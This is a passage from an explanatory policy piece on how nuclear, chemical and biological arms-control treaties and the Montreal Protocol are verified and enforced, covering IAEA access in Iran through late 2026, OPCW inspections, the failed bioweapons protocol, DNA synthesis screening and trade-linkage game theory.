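The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force. Since the early 2000s, the agency has increasingly planned inspections around each country as a whole, working out the routes the country could take to get enough material for a bomb. Inspectors still concentrate on the material because a country can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out. The paper adds that detection methods have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. The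 agency has no spies of its own, so it also depends on other governments to share intelligence about hidden sites.

### North Korea was caught early

The IAEA can punish a state that cheats only through measures such as cutting off technical help. Its 35-nation Board of Governors can report the violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either. Those five are also the recognised nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

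North Korea was the first big test. It admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so they could use the ratio of the two to work out when the plutonium was last purified. The results pointed to several rounds of reprocessing, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste sites. North Korea would almost certainly not have let an American team into the plant to take those samples.

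In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, as their agreement allowed. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, partly because China opposed sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty, but in 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of its earlier activities.

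The United States then negotiated a freeze directly with North Korea, which stopped its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal held back plutonium production for eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The Board reported the case to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea tested five more by 2017.

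The inspectors found the discrepancy within months, more than a decade before the first test, but governments could not agree on what to do about it. They hesitated because a war in Korea could have killed enormous numbers of people and because China did not want its neighbour to collapse, problems that better measurements would not have solved.

### Iran before the attacks

Inspectors learned of Iran's hidden enrichment work late. An exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the IAEA later established that Iran had been hiding enrichment work for 18 years. Once inspectors had access, environmental sampling helped them find particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, although many turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand equipment.

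The Board did not find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement until September 2005, and it reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. Britain, France and Germany had wanted time to negotiate. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting for them. Iran kept enriching uranium, but the sanctions gave it something to bargain for. In a 2015 agreement it agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, keep only a small stockpile and allow unusually close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions.

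The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 percent. Inspectors could still measure the declared stock and how fast it was growing.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day and the United States later joined in, both without Security Council authorisation. That September the Council's old sanctions returned under a veto-proof procedure in the 2015 agreement, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

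### Access in Iran in late 2026

The June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran and ended the IAEA's ability to keep track of the uranium. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not touched, but not to the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

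Access has since narrowed further. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which is undamaged and runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

The IAEA last estimated Iran's most worrying stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. This stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA should normally check it every month but has been unable to for a year and a half. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

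Iran may also have another enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025, it told the agency about a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

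Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. It also worried that information about its programme would leak, and complained that the United States was offering a reward of up to $20 million for such information. The trade-off between detection and disclosure is acute here, because finding the uranium would also identify a target. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported the Iranian ambassador's argument that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

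The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access. Iran says it will resume full safeguards once conditions allow. Its fear of another attack is reasonable, but neither the treaty nor its safeguards agreement lets it suspend inspections on those grounds.

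For now, the IAEA can check little in Iran besides the fuel at Bushehr. It cannot tell whether the highly enriched uranium is still where it was before the attacks, or whether Iran is enriching more, so it has no basis for concluding whether Iran is building a bomb. If inspectors returned and found less than 440.9 kg of this uranium, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble, had been lost in the bombing or had gone to a secret plant.

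## Chemical weapons with inspections, biological weapons without

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one of them. Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent ingredient. The chlorine that disinfects drinking water killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Governments have therefore banned both kinds of weapon without banning the civilian industries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not.

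### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic policing. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but counts as a chemical weapon in a bomb. This rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, also covers toxic chemicals that haven't been invented yet.

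Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies must declare and how closely inspectors check them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) explains the declaration rules, and the OPCW (2025) published the inspection figures for 2024.

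| Chemicals | Example | Main rule | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | No country may hold more than one tonne in total | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declare production, processing, use and trade | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a war gas | Declare production and trade | 10 | 10 |
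| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declare plants making over 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 137 | 8 |

The threshold is lower for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain them, so a plant that handles these elements may have equipment suitable for making weapons.

Companies report to a national authority, which sends the OPCW a declaration each year. At least 66 members had activities to declare for 2025, according to the OPCW (2026). Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. They give 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for four days. At Schedule 3 plants and those making unlisted chemicals, they give five days' notice and normally stay for one. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule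 1 chemicals. They seldom take samples. The OPCW planned to take them on six of its 200 industry inspections in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

The OPCW cut its inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and has been slow to restore them. It planned 210 for 2026 and aims to return to its old target of 241 in 2027. Even that would cover only a small share of plants. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors made 13 visits to Britain's roughly 69 producers of unlisted organic chemicals. At that rate, they would reach each producer about once every 16 years. Routine inspections can make it risky to misuse a declared plant, but a government that wanted to cheat could build an undeclared one.

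### Surprise inspections and trade secrets

The treaty covers undeclared plants through challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands, and must let the team into the site within four and a half days of landing.

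No member had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). A member that requested one might have to reveal some of its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a request in return. Members have instead asked for special missions, for instance in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain. These missions can identify a poison and sometimes who used it, but they usually depend on the consent of the country where the attack took place. They do not inspect a suspected attacker's laboratories. Some members are also unprepared for a challenge inspection. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 had still not told the OPCW where a team could enter the country.

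Governments and companies accepted the right to inspect anywhere partly because of managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected side protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. If a site has many similar rooms, they may ask the inspectors to choose a few at random, which limits what the inspectors see without letting staff predict which rooms they will visit. Staff may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. The inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that displays only matches with the OPCW's database, which keeps the rest of a company's recipe hidden. If the inspected government withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

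Producers of unlisted organic chemicals can use managed access in routine inspections too. Managed access eases the conflict between detection and disclosure that Coe and Vaynman described, because inspectors look for a limited set of chemicals and do not need to know how the rest of the plant works. It would help less if the forbidden activity looked exactly like a trade secret.

### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

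In the 1980s Iraq made mustard gas and nerve agents partly with chemicals and equipment from Western companies, and the chemical industry no longer wanted to be associated with such weapons. Its trade groups advised the treaty's negotiators for years, and companies hosted trial inspections that showed which rules would work in a plant. Companies could also see that governments would tighten export rules anyway, and a treaty they had helped to shape was likely to be more predictable.

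Chemical companies also stood to lose sales if their own country stayed out of the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the same ban has covered Schedule 2 chemicals. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if its government certifies that the buyer will use them for permitted purposes and not pass them on. During the American debate over ratification, the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that staying outside the treaty could cost American companies $600 million a year. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

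Article XI of the treaty calls for the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and forbids members to restrict that trade in ways that conflict with the treaty. In 2024 the OPCW ran 97 training programmes and other activities for 2,765 experts. Iran and some developing countries complain that rich members break Article XI through the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials. The group's members reply that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. The treaty does not specify how to reconcile the two duties.

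Members can also ask for help if someone attacks or threatens them with chemical weapons. Ukraine has received training and 90 advanced chemical detectors, funded by voluntary contributions.

The treaty had 87 members when it took effect and now has 193. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The trade limits probably helped, especially in countries with large chemical industries, but they do not explain why states that trade few listed chemicals joined. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this treaty lets no member keep the banned weapon, so states could join without accepting permanently unequal terms. Even so, by November 2025, 62 members still lacked some or all of the national laws they need to enforce the ban against their own companies and citizens.

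### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

Eight members declared stockpiles, including the United States, Russia, India and one that still insists on not being named. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. By then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes in the most dangerous category, except about three tonnes that members had withdrawn for permitted uses. Members also destroyed 74 weapons factories and converted 23 to peaceful use. Japan is still clearing up chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

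Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States instead agreed on a plan for Syria to join the treaty and surrender its arsenal. Syria, which was still fighting a civil war, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried the most dangerous ones away by June 2014, and other countries destroyed them.

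But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on several towns and attacked Ltamenah with sarin in 2017. Investigators from a joint United Nations and OPCW inquiry also blamed Syria for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April, which killed more than 80 people. Russia vetoed renewing that inquiry, so in 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. The United States, Britain and France also bombed Syrian sites that year, without Security Council authorisation. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. None of this persuaded Bashar al-Assad's government to give a full account of its programme.

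Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. By November 2025 its teams had visited 19 sites and concluded that Assad's officials had deliberately hidden important parts of the programme. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

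The inspectors had long known that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not get the access they wanted until the government changed. They now need money, because Syria cannot afford the work and the OPCW relies on voluntary donations, rather than its regular budget, for most of its own costs there. Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

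The war in Ukraine has exposed a different gap in inspections. The treaty bans tear gas in war but allows police to use it, and members do not have to let inspectors check their stocks of it. Laboratories working for the OPCW have three times found CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine collected near the front line. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemicals, so the OPCW's visits did not determine who had used them.

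### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose. It forbids biological agents and toxins whose types or quantities have no peaceful justification. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectorate, and it does not require members to declare civilian laboratories.

Governments left inspections out of the biological weapons treaty partly because they thought little was at stake. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after advisers judged the weapons slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear arms. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and American officials doubted that inspections could work. Negotiators therefore separated biological weapons from chemical ones, which armies had found useful and would not give up without better evidence that their rivals were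 doing the same.

Biological weapons programs are also harder to detect through inspections. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material entering and leaving a plant, but microbes multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour can produce more than a million descendants in ten hours, so a missing gram is weak evidence of a weapons program, and a country does not need to keep a stockpile. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, and researchers need them to develop vaccines. This is why Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in their "dead zone".

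A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten council members abstained.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then broke it. In the 1970s it built up Biopreparat, the network behind the smallpox weapon. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and also worked on anthrax and plague. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it.

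In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments pressed Moscow privately, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw a chamber for testing explosive devices and far more production capacity than vaccine work seemed to need. A staff member at one institute told a visitor that it was working with smallpox virus. The Soviet hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the two countries. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

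The 1991 visits are the best evidence on whether biological inspections can work. They gave specialists strong grounds for suspicion, although the visitors already knew from a defector where to look. They did not produce evidence that the Soviet government would accept as proof.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After these revelations and the discovery of Iraq's biological weapons programme, treaty members spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a verification protocol. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a full draft of about 210 pages. It would have required members to declare their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other facilities. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared facilities, with two weeks' notice, and could have investigated suspected violations.

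On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no amount of redrafting would fix it. That December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference in disarray.

The United States objected mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats. A government could work in a small undeclared laboratory, or clean up a declared one before visitors arrived, and then cite the successful visit as evidence of innocence. Supporters, including most European governments, replied that visits would be useful even if they did not prove compliance, because they would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that a suspicious declaration could lead to an investigation. The Soviet case supports their argument for large programmes, which need big fermenters and test chambers. It is weaker evidence for small programmes, and a small amount of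 a contagious virus may be enough to start an epidemic.

American drug companies worried that visits would expose their secrets. A chemical company can often patent a molecule and publish its structure, but a drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe it has spent years improving. A visitor could carry off living cells on a swab and grow more. Even an innocent company might suffer if word spread that weapons inspectors had called. Supporters pointed out that the draft let the host decide how much visitors could see during a random visit, and that drug companies already admitted safety regulators. The comparison is imperfect because regulators do not come from rival countries. Still, such managed access could have dealt with much of the companies' concern, though it would have made the visits even less likely to detect anything.

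The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence research. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet biological bomblet and a small germ factory from commercially available parts, to study what an enemy could do. Officials said the work was defensive and used no dangerous agents in those projects. But to outsiders it would have looked much like the start of a weapons programme. Other governments therefore had reason to want visits, and the United States had reason to avoid them.

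A fourth dispute was over trade. Iran and others wanted the protocol to curb the Australia Group's export controls. The United States feared that the protocol would weaken these controls, although the draft did not abolish them.

Supporters also complained that the United States had helped weaken the protocol by pressing for fewer declarations and less intrusive visits, and then rejected it for being weak. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the protocol would have worked. China, Iran and several other countries also still objected to parts of the text, and the American rejection spared them from having to accept or refuse it.

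### Talks in 2026 and proposals to use AI

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged voluntary annual reports on their laboratories and biodefence work since the late 1980s, but many do not file them and nobody checks them. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including its compliance and verification measures. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine (2025), thought stronger rules were unlikely in the near term but argued that the treaty would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

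The working group has made the most progress on creating a body to advise members on new science. At its August 2026 session, delegates moved closer to agreeing on how often this body would report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They remained divided over export controls, which had also been a problem for the protocol. They had five negotiating days left before reporting to a review conference in 2027. When those days began on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

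President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In the speech, he did not say what data the system would use or who would run it. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes existing AI tools that look for anomalies in data from nuclear reprocessing plants, and suggests using AI to search trade records for suspicious purchases. Similar software could compare a country's scientific papers, equipment orders and satellite images with the biological activities it declares.

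Software of this kind could help inspectors decide where to look, but the biological treaty has no inspectors. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of them secretly making weapons, and a program flags 90 percent of the weapons laboratories and 1 percent of the others. It would flag four or five weapons laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, and someone would have to visit them all to tell them apart. These numbers are invented and rather optimistic about the program's accuracy, since developers have very few confirmed violations to train it on. The biological treaty also doesn't require governments to provide the steady supply of measurements that AI can draw on under nuclear safeguards.

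### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A more practical check is to examine what people order from DNA suppliers. Laboratories routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. This saves researchers a lot of work, but it could also help someone build a dangerous virus without getting a sample. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had used purchased DNA to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

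To screen an order, a company first compares it with a database of genes from dangerous microbes and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist checks whether the sequence is really hazardous, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It may then ask for more information, refuse the order or report it to the authorities. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, requires its members to screen and has estimated that they hold about 80 percent of the market.

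Screening can miss dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Updated software caught 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

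Better software will not solve the problem of suppliers outside the consortium, because screening costs a supplier money, delays some orders and annoys honest customers, while everyone shares the safety it provides. A supplier that does not screen can charge less and deliver faster, and it will also attract the customers who most want to avoid questions. Each country has a similar incentive to keep its rules loose, because strict rules may send business to suppliers abroad.

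Governments can reduce that advantage through their power as buyers. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. This resembles the chemical treaty's trade limits, since a foreign supplier would have had to screen to keep those customers. In May 2025, soon after the rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Such a rule does not cover customers who pay with their own money. Laboratories can also make DNA on site with benchtop machines, and then no supplier checks the sequence unless the manufacturer has built screening into the machine.

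## The Montreal Protocol: trade bans and a fund to bring every country in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set stricter limits on trade with non-members than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect ten years later. Every country now belongs to the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves it, reported in November 2026 that members had phased out 99.5 percent of these chemicals.

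Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a household. The CFCs that replaced these gases from the 1930s were neither flammable nor poisonous in ordinary use. Manufacturers also used CFCs in spray cans, foam insulation and asthma inhalers, and to clean circuit boards.

The harm came from the same stability that made CFCs safe to handle. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it takes an oxygen atom from one, releases it, and can then react with another. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. CFCs spread around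 the world within a few years, so the damage to the ozone layer was the same whichever country released them.

### The working parts of the treaty

Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. To take effect, it needed at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. It met both conditions in time to start on 1 January 1989.

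The treaty limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes, and defines consumption so that governments can calculate it from factory and customs records:

consumption = production + imports − exports

At first, members promised only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. They have since tightened the schedule several times. A two-thirds vote can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify for itself.

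Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year got ten more years to make the original cuts, and later deadlines for most of the chemicals added since.

| Chemicals | Main use | Deadline for richer countries | Deadline for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Refrigeration, foam, sprays | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil and crops | 2005 | 2015 |
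| HCFCs | Replacing CFCs | 2020, with a small allowance for repairs | 2030, with a small allowance for repairs |
| HFCs | Replacing CFCs and HCFCs | Cut by 85 percent by 2036 | Cut by 80 or 85 percent by 2045 or 2047 |

HCFCs do less damage to ozone than CFCs. HFCs do almost none, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so members added them to the protocol in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all the countries bound by the amendment have met their first targets.

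Members can exempt a use after the deadline if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and has no practical alternative. The main case was asthma inhalers. Patients kept using CFC inhalers for years while companies tested replacements.

The treaty also restricts trade with states that have not joined. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from these states, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed not to import refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs from them. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, and concluded that this was not feasible. A state outside the treaty could avoid the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits. The ban therefore gave companies little reason to move their factories to such a state.

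China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. Both expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators, and they wanted help paying for alternatives to CFCs. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory switches to another chemical, for example, the fund may pay for new equipment, but not for expanding the factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

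A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones runs the fund. Three United Nations agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. Larger grants usually arrive in instalments, and a country that misses its targets can lose later ones.

Donors have paid roughly $5 billion into the fund since 1991. In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and nearly half of the new budget is unspent money carried over. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The budget covers 57 percent of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

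### How a trade ban changes the game

In the earlier example of 100 countries, a contribution cost a country 1 and gave it back only 0.05, so no country had reason to contribute. Suppose that members now refuse to trade with outsiders, and that staying out costs a country 2 times the share of countries already in. When k others have joined, the gain from joining is

0.05 − 1 + 2 × k/100

The more countries have joined, the more the next one gains by joining. The first to join loses 0.95, the 48th loses 0.01, the 49th gains 0.01, and the last gains 1.03. A country therefore gains by joining once 48 others have joined. It is stable for all countries to join or for none to join, but each country is 4 better off if all join.

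The trade ban does not bring in the first 48 countries, since none of them wants to go first. An entry threshold solves this by binding nobody until 49 countries have ratified, which is enough to make joining worthwhile. A government can therefore ratify early without risk. Once the treaty takes effect, outsiders gain by joining and no member gains by leaving. The Montreal Protocol required only 11 ratifications, but the ratifying countries had to account for two-thirds of world consumption, which meant including most of the largest users.

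This arithmetic assumes that refusing to trade costs the members nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, drop that assumption and let outsiders retaliate with tariffs of their own. Suppose there are N identical countries, f is what a country saves by not contributing, and g is what it gains from free trade with one partner instead of a tariff war. Joining then pays once the number of other members exceeds

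(N − 1)/2 + f/(2g)

With the numbers above, f is 0.95 and g is 0.02, so the tipping point rises from 48 to 74. If g(N − 1) is smaller than f, a country is never better off joining, and the trade threat is useless.

The tipping point in this model is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each other country is equally likely to join or stay out will therefore stay out, although all countries would be better off if they all joined. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, and he assumed that outsiders would have agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise isn't credible. If an attempt to link trade to a public good fails, countries could end up in a trade war without getting the public good.

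### The card experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to hold back. The instructions mentioned neither trade nor public goods. Each group first played five rounds in which trade did not depend on contributing. It then voted four times on whether to link the two, playing five more rounds after each vote.

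In half of the groups the gains from trade were high, and under linkage a player did better by handing in a red card if at least three of the other four players did too. In the rest the gains were low, and a player did better only if all four others handed one in. The groups also used one of two voting rules. Under one, a single vote imposed linkage on the whole group. The other worked like a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries join. Linkage needed three votes when the trade gains were high and four when they were low, and if it passed, everyone who had voted for it had to contribute. Twenty groups played each combination.

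| Gains from trade | Votes needed to link | Groups that linked at the first vote | Groups that linked at the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| High | 3 of 5, binding | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Low | 1 of 5 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Low | 4 of 5, binding | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Groups that chose not to link at the last vote contributed between 17 and 36 percent of the time. Groups took longer to adopt linkage under the binding vote, but once they did, it almost always worked. When one player could impose linkage and the gains from trade were low, fewer than half of the groups coordinated. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed either kept failing or gave up on linking.

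The binding vote raised average earnings only when the trade gains were low. When the gains were high, the groups that waited lost about as much as the groups that failed. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version in which linkage needed a majority but players who voted for it didn't have to contribute. This version did no better than letting one player decide, so the commitment to contribute mattered more than the vote.

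Governments are in a very different position from five anonymous students with printed payoffs, because they differ in size and can only guess how much trade they would lose. The experiment also assumed that trade would stay free if nobody linked it to anything. However, Barrett and Dannenberg cite some evidence from the real treaty. The economist Ulrich Wagner found that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol led other countries to join because of the trade restrictions.

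### Cheap substitutes and industry interests

The trade ban and the fund may have mattered less than this suggests, because CFCs were easy to give up. The United States had banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers quickly found other propellants. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. By those estimates, the United States would have gained by making the cuts even if no other country had, so the early members may not have needed any threats.

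Industry had commercial reasons to accept limits. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long opposed regulation. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs. American producers had already lost most of the spray-can market at home and wanted foreign rivals to face the same rules. They could also expect to sell newer chemicals at higher prices.

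Methyl bromide supports this explanation. The same treaty covers it, with the same fund and similar trade rules, but farmers had no equally good replacement for it on some crops. American strawberry growers were still using it under exemptions more than ten years after the 2005 deadline.

The substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the treaty. In 1987, nobody was selling a direct replacement for the CFC used in household refrigerators. DuPont had shelved its research around 1980 because the likely replacements would cost several times as much as CFCs, and companies resumed the work when limits began to look likely. Cheap substitutes also don't explain why China and India stayed out until they were offered money, or why small countries with no chemical industry joined.

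The most plausible explanation is that self-interest led the United States and other rich countries to act first, while the fund and the trade ban brought in most of the rest. Nobody can say with much confidence how much the fund and the ban each contributed, because they began within a few years of each other and influenced the same governments.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Members report their own production and trade every year, and a committee follows up when the figures exceed the limits. Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. The other members gave it a new timetable and restricted its exports, and donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. This approach depends on governments reporting the problem.

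By 2010 members were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) meanwhile kept measuring it in air samples from remote places. Sunlight destroys about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so scientists can work out how much the world is releasing:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

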